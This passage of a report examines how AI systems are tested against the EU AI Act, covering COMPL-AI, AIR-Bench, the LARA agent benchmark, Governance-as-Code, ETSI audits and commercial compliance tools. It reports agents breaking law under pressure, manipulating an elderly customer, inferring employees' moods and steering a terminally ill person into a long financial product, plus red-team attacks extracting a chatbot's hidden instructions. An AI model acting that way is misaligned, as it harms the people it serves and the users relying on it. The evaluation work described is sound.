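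COMPL-AI also narrows the cybersecurity requirement. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate protection for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure, but COMPL-AI tests whether users can trick a model into revealing a secret password or breaking its rules. A company could do well on these tests and still leave the model's files open to theft.

### What the average hides

GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 is the mean of 0.83, 1.00, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.98. Without the privacy category, where the tests barely distinguish between models, it would be 0.80. The paper also reports an overall score of 0.81, which averages the technical requirements directly instead of grouping them by principle first.

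Averaging also lets good results make up for a violation. Traceability is one of four requirements under one of five principles, so it contributes only 5% of the total. GPT-4 Turbo completely failed the watermark test, which is based on a legal duty, but its overall score was only 0.05 lower than the 0.89 it would have received with a perfect watermark. The researchers used simple averages because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But a developer must meet every duty that applies to it, so a list of separate results would reflect the law better than an average.

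Missing tests also make the ranking less reliable. Claude 3 Opus came second with 0.82 but had no interpretability score. If it had matched GPT-4 Turbo's 0.98 on that requirement, the two models would have tied at 0.84.

Even a useless model can get a high score. In one discrimination test, the model guesses from personal details whether someone earns more than a certain amount, and the researchers compare its guesses for men and women. The score doesn't depend on whether the guesses are correct. A model that put everyone in the same income group would therefore get a perfect 1.00, the score that Yi-34B and Mistral-7B received.

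Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI isn't an official audit tool and that nobody can convert its scores into compliance verdicts until concrete standards exist. A Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements, according to The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations*.

The 2024 scores are out of date because the test suite has been rebuilt. *COMPL-AI*, the project's current description by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, includes harder capability tests and new tests of honesty and factual accuracy, and warns against comparing old and new scores. The suite still uses calibration to assess interpretability, and it no longer lists benchmarks for privacy, copyright or watermarks. The developers plan to add support for the Code's safety and security chapter.

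### Testing for refusals with AIR-Bench

AIR-Bench 2024, by Yi Zeng and colleagues, draws on eight government regulations from the EU, the United States and China and on 16 company policies. It sorts the risks named in them into 314 detailed categories. Most of its 5,694 prompts ask a model to do something that at least one of these documents treats as a risk, and a model does well if it refuses. Prandi and colleagues note that the results varied considerably between models.

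AIR-Bench's detailed list makes it easy to see which kinds of request a model handles badly. But the list draws on companies' terms of use, which can forbid things that are legal, so the total score doesn't measure compliance with any law. Unlike China's standard, AIR-Bench would also give full marks to a model that refused everything.

### Agents under pressure to break the law

LARA, a tool that the European non-profit Aithos released in June 2026, tests how models behave as agents. Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* describes ten scenarios, four based on the GDPR and six on the AI Act. Each gives the agent tools such as email and customer records, and a goal it can reach only by breaking a particular provision. In one scenario, an elderly customer worries about routine messages from her device, and the agent has instructions to sell every customer an upgrade.

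Another model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the results of the agent's actions. It adapts its strategy to overcome resistance and can read the agent's internal reasoning. Three models then read the conversation and the legal text and decide whether the agent complied. They also note other behaviour, such as signs that the agent suspects a test.

Aithos ran more than 3,000 simulations with 12 models, or about 25 for each combination of model and scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 acted lawfully in 54% of cases, the highest rate, and the weakest model did so in 7%. Mitchell (2026), in *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says*, gives about 38% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A few days later the leaderboard included Claude Opus 4.8 with 63%, according to the technology company MolTrust (2026).

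The judges were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so all three also judged their own behaviour. Lawyers and other experts reviewed the verdicts and agreed with 96.7% of them. The review took more than 50 hours, only about a minute per simulation if they looked at every one. The experts corrected existing verdicts instead of writing their own, which may have made agreement more likely.

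These percentages don't predict how often agents break the law in ordinary use. Aithos points out that nobody told the agents to obey the law and that the auditor pushed them to break it. Another benchmark, *EU-Agent-Bench*, is closer to ordinary use because it gives agents harmless requests that they could fulfil either lawfully or unlawfully.

### Do LARA's scenarios fit the law?

Every model failed every run of two scenarios, but in both it is doubtful whether the agent's behaviour was illegal under the provision cited. In one, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement. Aithos reports that Claude Opus 4.7 used emails and activity to assess their mental state, and treats this as a violation of Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer emotions at work. However, Recital 44 describes the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces or voices,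 and the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit it in the same way. Analysing the content of emails would then fall outside the ban, though it could still violate the GDPR. Article 5(1)(f) itself doesn't mention biometric data, so a judge who relied on that text alone could easily miss the limit.

In the other scenario, the one with the elderly customer, Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter could pay the extra €13. That is manipulative, but Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting someone's age only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A court might not consider €13 significant. In a different LARA scenario, GPT-5.4 steered a terminally ill person into a 30-year financial product, which is much easier to recognise as harmful.

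Leaving out both doubtful scenarios and counting the other eight equally would raise Claude Opus 4.7's result from 54% to about 68% and GPT-5.5's from 38% to about 48%, but both results would still be poor.

Newswav's *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* describes a user who asked Claude which employees were likely to leave, based on their performance and leave requests. Claude ranked them on the third try. The AI Act generally treats software that evaluates employees as high-risk, so companies may use it if they meet the Act's requirements. Whether such a ranking is illegal would depend largely on how the employer used it.

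Two of the scenarios test duties that were not yet in force when Aithos published its results in June 2026, so failing them showed a risk of future violations, not a current breach. One tests human oversight, which is among the duties for high-risk systems that don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The other tests whether an agent conceals that it is an AI, and the disclosure duty took effect in August 2026.

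Headlines about models that "fail" EU law also obscure who is responsible. Aithos says that if an agent breaks the law, the organisation providing or deploying it is liable, not the company that supplies the underlying model. That is broadly right, although a model developer is also a provider when it sells an agent under its own name. A deployer can add instructions, block certain actions or require human approval. LARA's scores show how well a model resists an unlawful instruction without those safeguards.

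### Why GPT-5.5 scores 38 and 76

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) also invokes the AI Act, but gives GPT-5.5 a much better result.

| | LARA | EuroSafeAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's score | About 38% | 76 of 100, grade B |
| Basis | Ten provisions of the AI Act and the GDPR | The AI Act, European human rights case law and EuroSafeAI's own protocols |
| What it tests | Whether an agent refuses to break the law to reach a goal | Support for human rights and democracy, historical accuracy, and avoidance of socially harmful actions |
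| Calculation | Share of simulations in which the agent complied | Average of the scores shown |

Both scores can be correct because they measure different behaviors. A model can defend human rights when asked about them and still pressure a customer when instructed to sell. EuroSafeAI's criteria are also less closely based on the Act, which doesn't require a model to endorse democracy or describe history accurately.

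EuroSafeAI labels its scores preliminary, and the calculation is unclear. The page lists four equally weighted criteria but shows only three scores for each model. GPT-5.5 scores 59, 100 and 68, which average 76. The top five models all score 100 in one category, so it raises their totals without separating them, as privacy does in COMPL-AI. Without that category, GPT-5.5 would average about 64 and drop to a C.

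A company that wants to use GPT-5.5 for customer service would learn little from either total. LARA's published transcripts are more useful because they show how the model treated a worried customer and which instruction the company would have to change.

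## Automating the checks and repeating them when the system changes

A test result describes a system as it was on the day of the test. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs may reword its instructions to a language model one week, give the model new job descriptions to consult the next, and switch to a newer model a month later. Each change can alter the rankings and leave the existing test report out of date.

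*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) measured this effect in an advisory chatbot that looks up passages in 84,000 documents before it answers. The company rebuilt the document collection three times in six weeks, and nobody reassessed the chatbot afterwards. Its rate of invented facts on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's lifecycle, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after it goes on sale. Neither sets a schedule for repeating tests. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's obligation to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, so providers have more freedom to design their own.

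### Which changes require a new conformity assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose the provider assessed. Under the Commission's general guide to product law, the provider needn't repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect.

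Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system for promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear, since the system does the same task but affects more people |
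| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Unclear, since results may shift between groups |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear, since the code stays the same but the risks may not |
| The vendor switches to a newer language model | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it |

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. A provider often can't tell whether a change affects compliance until it has rerun the tests, so it should retest first and classify the change afterwards.

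Article 3(23) doesn't mention a model's weights (its learned parameters), yet Paul and Nandy assume that rebuilding a document collection falls below the threshold because the weights stay the same. An unplanned rebuild that doubles the error rate could well affect compliance with Article 15, and Schnurr lists new data sources and revised prompts among the changes that might do so.

A provider can avoid some new assessments by planning for changes in the initial assessment. The maker of the CV program could state that it will retrain the program every quarter on the same kind of applications and release the new version only if it meets the original pass marks. A broad plan saves work later, but the provider has to show at the start that the program will stay within the plan's limits.

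Small updates can also add up. Ten updates that each lower recall by half a percentage point lower it by five points in total, though none looks substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of accumulated updates, but warns about the extra work. His paper, which recommends keeping routine updates outside the rule, had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Without waiting for the AI Office, providers can compare each new version with the one they originally assessed rather than with the previous one.

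A change to one system can also harm another. In Schnurr's hospital example, an update improves a program that scores patients' risk before surgery. A ward alarm from a different vendor uses those scores to set its thresholds, so the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

### Turning requirements into code

"Policy as code" means writing rules so that a computer can check them automatically. Software developers often build such checks into the pipeline that each new version goes through before release. Governance-as-Code, Paul and Nandy's framework, applies this technique to the Act's high-risk requirements and its duty to mark AI-generated content. The framework has 43 pass-or-fail criteria in six modules, and every check leaves a record tied to an article of the Act.

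| Module | Criteria | Main articles | When it runs | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | Before release | The model's developer has published a machine-readable summary of the training data |
| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | Before release | The document collection is the one the company assessed |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | At release | The system resists enough attacks |
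| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | At release | Answers don't vary with the user's apparent age or gender |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | In use | Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | In use | Log entries carry the number of the request they belong to |

The framework also defines five triggers for retesting: a changed document collection, edited prompts, a new adapter (a small add-on that modifies a model), a shift in the system's outputs over 24 hours, and a new ability found in monthly checks. For the least serious changes, it requires only an automatic robustness test within four hours. More serious changes also require a manual risk review within 48 hours, and a new ability requires a full reassessment.

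Automation works best for controls. For example, a computer can detect a single changed file by comparing digital fingerprints of two document collections. Before a computer can check an open term such as "appropriate" robustness, someone has to supply a number. Paul and Nandy want companies to declare and justify every such number instead of hiding it in the code.

### A pass mark based on the provider's own claim

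For robustness, they calculate the pass mark with this formula:

pass mark = the larger of (floor) and (claimed baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the performance that the provider claims in its technical documentation. The tolerated drop is how far the system may fall below that claim, and the floor is a minimum for the field. With a baseline of 0.95, a tolerated drop of 0.03 and a floor of 0.90, the pass mark is 0.92. A provider that claims less faces a lower pass mark until it reaches the floor:

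| Claimed baseline | Baseline less 0.03 | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A system that resists 91% of attacks therefore fails if its provider claimed 0.95 and passes if its provider claimed 0.93. This is partly reasonable, because customers may have relied on the higher claim, and a provider that claims too little may lose sales. But only the floor stops a provider from setting itself an easy test. Paul and Nandy would take the floor from a published benchmark, such as the language model suite HELM, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. Until a standard sets the number, the provider picks the benchmark and so in effect chooses the floor.

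The provider also has to keep the baseline fixed. If it adopts each new result as the next baseline, the system's performance can slip from 0.95 to 0.92 and then to 0.90 without any test failing.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose a provider tries 200 new attacks every week on a system that resists 95% of attacks in the long run. If the pass mark is 92%, the system will fail about 2.4% of these tests by chance. Over a year of weekly tests, the chance of at least one such failure is about 71%. The provider should decide beforehand how to follow up a failure, for example with one larger test, so that nobody can rerun the test until the system passes.

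### What the two case studies show

Paul and Nandy tried their framework on the advisory chatbot, which they classify as high-risk, and on a generator of marketing text. They compared it with manual audits by lawyers and engineers. The framework found all eight problems the auditors had confirmed in the chatbot and all four in the marketing generator. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours of work with the framework, compared with 72 for the manual audit, and 14 of the 18 hours were spent reviewing failures the software had flagged.

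Some of the findings were serious. Of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was supposed to withhold. The marketing generator's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims.

The comparison covers only two systems and doesn't report false alarms, which matters because software that flagged everything would also have found all twelve problems. The paper also doesn't report how long the checks take to set up, and for a company with one product, that time could use up much of the saving.

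Paul and Nandy acknowledge that what counts as a problem also depends on their reading of the law. They classify the marketing generator as subject only to transparency duties, yet three of its four problems fall under Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply to high-risk systems. Fixing those three may be good practice, but under their classification the Act doesn't require it.

### A bias check that rewards small samples

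To check for bias, the framework sends the system the same question many times while varying the user's implied age, income, region or gender. It then measures eight features of the answers, such as how often they include a disclaimer and whether they stress risk or opportunity. The system passes if none of the eight differs significantly between groups.

A company can make the test less likely to find a statistically significant difference by asking fewer questions. The invented results below cover one feature, the share of answers with a disclaimer. The framework tests eight features at once, so it applies a correction. At the usual 5% level, the smallest of the eight p-values must be below 0.00625 to count as significant.

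| Answers per group | Share with a disclaimer | Probability of a gap this large by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% and 40% | 0.29 | Passes |
| 500 | 30% and 40% | 0.0009 | Fails |

The same ten-point gap passes in the small test and fails in the larger one. In a very large test, even a trivial gap would fail, as with selection rates in hiring. The framework records the size of each difference, but the size doesn't decide the result.

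A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the system only if the data rule out anything larger. Suppose both groups received disclaimers in 30% of answers. With 50 answers per group, the true gap could still be as large as 18 points, so the company would have to collect more data. With 500 per group, it could be at most about 6 points.

Some differences are also justified. A good financial adviser would recommend less risk to someone about to retire than to a 25-year-old with the same savings. The chatbot's answers differed most in how they framed risk and how strongly they recommended an action, and a significance test can't show whether those differences reflect prejudice or good advice.

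### How many answers should people review?

The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and staff reviewed 50 of them. The framework judged this share, 0.4%, to be far too small to detect a "5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence. Whether that is right depends on what the review is for:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Answers to review |
|---|---|
| See at least one faulty answer if 5% are faulty | 59 |
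| Estimate the share of faulty answers to within 5 points, if it is probably about 5% | 73 |
| Estimate that share to within 5 points, whatever it is | 385 |

Fifty answers are nearly enough for the first aim, which follows the same arithmetic as the 59 melanomas, because they would include at least one faulty answer on 92% of days. They are far too few for the last aim. The share of traffic sampled hardly matters for either aim, since a random sample of 385 is about as informative for a million answers as for 12,000.

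Even a large sample provides only part of what Article 14 requires. Staff who review answers after users receive them can estimate how good the chatbot is, but they can't stop a bad answer. The framework therefore requires approval before irreversible actions and uses sampling only where the system may act by itself.

### A European specification for continuous assessment

ETSI, the third official European standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC, offers a more general method. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to turn requirements into automated measurements and repeat them. It isn't a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. ETSI also acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require continuous assessment.

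The organisation first lists the applicable laws and standards. It then identifies the risks and derives requirements, metrics and measurement methods from them. Those affected by the assessment, such as customers or regulators, review this plan at the start and again after significant changes. From then on, software collects evidence, compares it with the pass marks and updates the system's conformity status. A new round can start on a fixed date, when the organisation releases a new model, or when something goes wrong, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly.

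ETSI's rules for measurement address some of the weaknesses in Governance-as-Code. They require the organisation to justify each pass mark by the system's intended use, state how often it will repeat each test, and identify sources of uncertainty. If a testing tool uses AI, the organisation must also account for that tool's errors. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, though they applied only part of the guidelines they were working with.

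ETSI's own worked example shows how a check can still lose part of a requirement's meaning. A fictional company has an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets. The requirement is that *no* readable personal data appear in answers or logs. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner finds such data, and the pass mark is 0.5% or less. ETSI explains that zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. The measured rate is 0.3%, so the report declares the assistant "conformant", although some of those detections may be real leaks, which the requirement forbids.

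The sample report also omits the number of outputs scanned. If the scanner flagged 3 out of 1,000, the true rate could be almost 0.9%, well above the pass mark.

### Testing under supervision in regulatory sandboxes

Before selling a system, companies can also have it tested in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a national authority advises them on compliance. Participation is voluntary, but every EU country must set up at least one sandbox by August 2027. At the end, the authority issues an exit report that the company can use in later audits.

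Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, present free software for the technical tests in these programmes. They derived eleven requirements for the software from the Act, talks with authorities and their experience as testers. For example, it must run on the provider's own computers if data can't leave the company, and it must show lawyers and engineers the same results in different ways.

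The software uses a catalogue of tests and checklists, which so far has ten plug-ins covering the safety and robustness of language models and the performance of older kinds of machine learning. It stores the results in a common format. This would help authorities compare results across sandboxes, but Buscemi and colleagues haven't yet shown that the format suits specialised fields.

In this design, a technical tester chooses the tests in consultation with the provider, and the authority can demand a minimum set. The provider could use its influence to leave out a test its product would fail. The report therefore lists the selected tests, but the authority can spot an omission only if it knows which tests to expect.

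The team piloted part of the software with an Italian start-up whose chatbot helps companies write data protection assessments. An EU-funded project acted as the authority. In the first round, a noticeable share of attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and the chatbot resisted more attacks in the next round. The test report became an appendix to the exit report.

The pilot shows that testing during development can lead to improvements, but the paper doesn't report how large the improvement was. The testers also ran the attacks outside the new software and imported the results. They didn't try the tamper-evident log, which lets an authority detect whether anyone has altered an entry.

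### What a good evidence record contains

Such a log can prove that nobody changed a record, but not that the test was good. To judge the test, an assessor needs enough detail to repeat it and question the choices behind it. ETSI's sample report includes the system's version, the period, the requirement, the metric, the result, the pass mark and a link to the evidence. It should also give the number of cases, the uncertainty, the reason for the test and the person who made the decision.

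ETSI's fictional company keeps its measurements for 180 days. The provider of a high-risk system would have to keep its test reports longer, because they are part of the technical documentation, which Article 18 requires providers to keep for ten years after the system goes on sale.

For the CV program, a record could look like this, with invented results:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal duty and requirement | Article 15(1): the program forwards enough of the qualified applicants in every age group |
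| Interpretation | "Appropriate" accuracy means recall, for the reasons in the attached memo |
| System tested | Program version 4.2, with the language model's version, prompts, settings and cut-off |
| Reason for the test | The maker switched to a newer language model |
| Test data | 2,000 past applications, 800 of them qualified; source, date and digital fingerprint attached |
| Method | Script version 1.8; two recruiters marked each application independently |
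| Pass mark | 95% overall and 93% in each age group; the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach it. Fixed before the test |
| Overall result | 776 of 800 forwarded (97.0%; interval 95.6% to 98.0%) |
| Weakest group | Over-55s: 118 of 125 forwarded (94.4%; interval 88.9% to 97.3%) |
| Not tested | Applicants with foreign diplomas, because there were too few |
| Evidence | Every ranking and error, stored in a tamper-evident log |
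| Decision | Requirement met overall but not shown for over-55s. The head of testing delays the release until the team has more test cases |

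## Comparing compliance tools and services

The maker of the CV program can buy help with almost every step described so far. Companies sell questionnaires, software and outside assessments, and public bodies offer some tools for free. These products examine different things, and a review of documents alone can't establish how well a system works.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | Where the pass mark comes from | What comes out |
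|---|---|---|---|
| Classification questionnaire | Answers about the system's purpose, sector and users | It has none | A risk class and a list of duties |
| Governance platform | Policies, records and test reports | The customer decides when a control is in place | A list of controls, evidence and gaps |
| Technical evaluation | The system's outputs and test data | The customer or the vendor's default | Scores, alerts and blocked releases |
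| Outside assessment | Access to the system and its documentation | The assessor's method or the client's own targets | A private report, a public report and a seal |
| Public toolkit | Answers, documents and sometimes the model itself | Usually the user | A report |

### Questionnaires that classify a system

The European Commission runs a classification questionnaire, and the German testing organisation TÜV offers another, the Risk Navigator. The people who write the questions interpret the law for the user. Aguardic, a software vendor, says its questionnaire applies fixed rules, takes ten minutes and, unlike a language model, cannot invent an article number. But fixed rules can still be based on a misreading of a real article, and the mistake is then repeated for every user.

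In the main independent comparison of these tools, Tao and colleagues chose 12 of 45 AI Act checkers and ran six invented cases, including a CV-screening system, through the eight that were questionnaires. They found that TÜV's tool treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the Act bans only certain law enforcement uses in public places. Another vendor avoided this error by asking specifically about those uses.

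Ten of the 12 checkers covered prohibited practices and the high-risk class, but only four or five covered each of the substantive duties in Articles 9 to 15. The questionnaires' reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The figure was 34% for TÜV's tool and 83% for the Commission's. Some hedging is appropriate because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often left out which fact would settle the question.

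One chatbot in the sample ran on GPT-4o when it classified a system as prohibited, and on GPT-5 when it classified the same system as high-risk. Tao and colleagues didn't determine the correct legal answer for every output, so they couldn't measure how often each tool was right.

Users can also misunderstand good questions. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff as they classified their own AI systems with a purpose-built questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them, and several of these answered the question about prohibited practices by imagining possible misuse instead of the intended use. Only half of those who later rated their confidence felt able to use the tool without help.

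The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them had trouble with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether EU product law requires an outside body to assess their system. To answer it, an employee may need to know the details of several product laws. The study measured confidence and difficulty, but not how many employees chose the right class.

Experts disagree about some systems too. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues asked five AI ethics researchers to classify two open-source systems. All five considered a CV-ranking tool high-risk. For a program that analyses medical scans and also predicts body statistics, three answered "high-risk", one "prohibited", and one couldn't tell. The team had deliberately chosen a debatable case, and the experts weren't lawyers, so the split doesn't show how often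 specialists disagree.

An earlier study of real company systems, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), found that the risk class of about 40% of them was unclear under the draft law. A questionnaire works well for obvious cases like the CV program, and for harder ones it can at least give a lawyer a list of questions to answer.

### Platforms that map controls to laws

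A governance platform keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems and the controls that various laws require for them. Modulos' *Answer every framework from the same controls* describes a Swiss platform whose library divides the AI Act into 76 requirements and 132 controls. An AI agent reads the customer's evidence, gives each control a readiness score and lists gaps, but the customer's staff decide whether each control is complete. If a live test linked to a control later fails, the platform reopens the control.

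The US company Credo AI sells checklists called policy packs. According to Credo AI's *Policy Intelligence*, the company's policy, legal and technical experts derive them from laws and standards. Credo AI's *Enterprise AI Governance Platform* describes an intake form that the software fills with citations and recommended controls for the customer to review. The older of these pages gives the AI Act's maximum fine as 6% of worldwide revenue, the figure in the 2021 draft. The adopted Act sets 7%, so customers should check which version of the law each checklist follows.

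The vendors mainly argue that companies shouldn't have to repeat the same work. Of the 929 controls in Modulos' library, 453 apply to at least two of the 26 laws and standards it covers. A company that documents how it explains automated decisions can use the same evidence for the AI Act and rules in Colorado and California. Modulos' *EU AI Act compliance for enterprises* contrasts this with spreadsheets and outside consultants, which it describes as slow and likely to leave gaps between reviews.

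Reusing evidence saves work only if both laws require the same thing. A New York bias audit does not cover age, so if a platform counted it as sufficient evidence for Article 10 of the AI Act, nobody would examine how the CV program treats older applicants.

Shared mappings can also make companies' practices more consistent, which helps authorities compare them. But a misreading of the law in a policy pack affects every customer who relies on the pack, rather than just the one company that a lawyer's misreading would affect.

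Customers can look for such mistakes only if they can see the reasoning behind a mapping. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) reviewed ten commercial platforms and found that vendors typically keep their methods confidential. By contrast, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act* (2026) is a free 33-page table that matches provisions of the Act with general security controls and has a column for the rationale.

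Yang and colleagues also found that platforms explicitly covering the AI Act cost from $799 a month for VerifyWise to $170,000 a year for Collibra, though three vendors published no price. Their own research tool checks a description of a system against five laws for about $3. They had an interest in the comparison, which covers features and prices but not the quality of the results. No independent study appears to have tested whether commercial platforms' mappings are complete or their readiness scores are accurate.

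Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues provide some related evidence from their own free tool, TERE4AI, which writes requirements from a system's documentation. It produced 250 requirements for the two open-source systems, and the five experts rated a sample of 37. A majority considered all 37 correct and complete. But the experts judged completeness only against the passages each requirement cited, so a duty the tool had overlooked couldn't lower its score.

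### Services that test the system

Technical evaluation services examine how a system behaves. LatticeFlow AI, one of the developers of COMPL-AI, sells a library called Atlas that turns the AI Act and other frameworks into ready-to-run tests. Its menu lists the company's tests for Articles 15 and 50 of the Act. In *Measure and manage AI risk across the entire AI lifecycle*, a sales page for its software, SAP promises standardised results that make AI governance more consistent.

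The American company Openlayer offers both testing before release and monitoring in use. Openlayer's *High-Risk AI Model Evaluation Guide (July 2026)* (2026) advertises more than 100 ready-made tests, and customers can have the software block a new version that fails. According to the company's manual, *Tests configuration*, customers can set the pass mark for a system in use themselves or, for most tests, let the software learn an expected range from past results.

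A range learned from past results detects change, but it can't show whether those results were acceptable. Suppose the CV program has always selected older applicants 15 percentage points less often than younger ones. The same gap next week would pass because it falls within the expected range, while a sudden improvement to two points could fail.

No independent comparison of commercial testing services seems to exist. Two competent services could reach different verdicts on the same system, as LARA and EuroSafeAI did with GPT-5.5.

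### A five-point limit that isn't in Article 10

Openlayer's guide shows how a vendor's default can look like a legal limit. In the summary's sentence about Article 10, Openlayer tells companies to flag selection rates that differ by more than five percentage points. A table lists gaps below five points as evidence for Article 10, and the recommended release checks block any version with a larger gap. Article 10 contains no such number. Openlayer acknowledges this once, in brackets in the main text, and calls five points "a common industry baseline".

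The guide adds a three-point limit on differences between groups in "equal opportunity", the rate at which qualified people are selected. It also recommends a minimum of 85% for groundedness, or how well a model's sources support its answers. Neither number is in the Act.

A limit in percentage points also gives odd results when few applicants succeed:

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio | Five-point limit | Four-fifths rule |
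|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 44% | 6 points | 0.88 | Fails | Passes |
| 8% and 4% | 4 points | 0.50 | Passes | Fails |

In the second row, one group is twice as likely to succeed as the other, yet the program meets Openlayer's limit. Even if a program's true selection rate were 50% for both groups, a test with 200 applicants in each would show a gap of more than five points by chance about three times in ten.

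The limit can also conflict with other measures of fairness. The CV program in the earlier example had equal error rates but would exceed the limit by ten points. Raising older applicants' scores just to get the release approved could be direct discrimination.

A five-point limit can still be useful internally as a prompt to investigate gaps that might otherwise go unnoticed, as long as the company records the limit as its own choice and not as a legal requirement.

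The guide has legal errors that a buyer could catch by checking the Act. It cites Article 61 for monitoring after sale. That was the article's subject in the draft, but in the adopted Act it covers consent to testing in real-world conditions. The guide also gives August 2026 as the deadline for high-risk systems. Openlayer published the guide on 21 July, three days before the law postponing that deadline appeared in the Official Journal. Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule* gives the new date.

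### Outside assessment and who pays for it

Cairns and Dawson, writing for the assessment and insurance company Armilla AI in 2024, argued that many companies would need outside assessors. They noted that the Act's exact testing requirements were ambiguous and that some companies had hundreds of models to check. Armilla AI's *Assess Risk* offers proprietary tests of accuracy, fairness and resilience. Armilla AI says clients receive an internal report with suggested fixes, a public report for customers, and a seal they can display.

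A private seal of this kind doesn't replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires, and it creates no presumption of conformity. Its value depends on how much customers trust the assessor.

The assessed company pays for the work and usually hopes for a good result. Armilla AI's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales* markets the report and seal to AI vendors as a way to win customers. In Armilla AI's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System*, a co-founder of the software company Accend says the company needed an independent audit quickly to bid for work with a large financial technology company. An assessor that fails many such clients could lose business to a more lenient competitor.

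Armilla's specialists also help clients fix weaknesses, so the company could end up assessing the results of its own advice. Article 31 of the AI Act prohibits official assessment bodies from providing consultancy that might conflict with their independence, but this doesn't apply to private seals. None of this shows that Armilla is lenient, but no independent study appears to have compared several paid assessors' verdicts on the same AI system.

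Evidence from another field suggests that how auditors are paid can affect what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some plants instead received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a plant was compliant. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment.

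Armilla has a financial reason to assess products carefully, because it offers a warranty that reimburses customers if a product doesn't perform as promised. Armilla says this warranty is backed by insurance. If it approved bad products, it would face claims. But Accend's warranty covered Accend's own performance targets. An employer with a similar warranty might recover its money if the CV program missed its accuracy target, but the warranty would pay nothing to a wrongly rejected applicant.

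Companies that may seek certification are also helping to design it. *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the founding members of the Appia Foundation, which promotes certification and conformity assessment for AI. Such companies know a great deal about testing AI, but they benefit if their own products can easily earn a certificate.

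### Public toolkits

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify in 2022 and released the software as open source in 2023. A company answers questions about eleven principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and provides supporting documents. The software also tests the fairness, robustness and explainability of some conventional machine learning models. A related tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models.

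AI Verify runs on the company's own computers and produces a report, but it doesn't certify that a system is safe or unbiased. Its principles draw on international AI ethics frameworks, so a good report doesn't show that a system complies with the EU's AI Act. The maker of the CV program could use the fairness tests for free, but would still have to choose the test data and justify the metric and pass mark.

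Public tools can also help the authorities. NAIC (2026), the association of US state insurance regulators, planned to pilot an evaluation tool from March to September 2026. The participating states would suggest clearer definitions and better questions, and the association would release updated versions for public comment. With this tool, regulators choose the questions, so an insurer can't pick a test that it expects to pass. No independent comparison of public toolkits appears to exist either.

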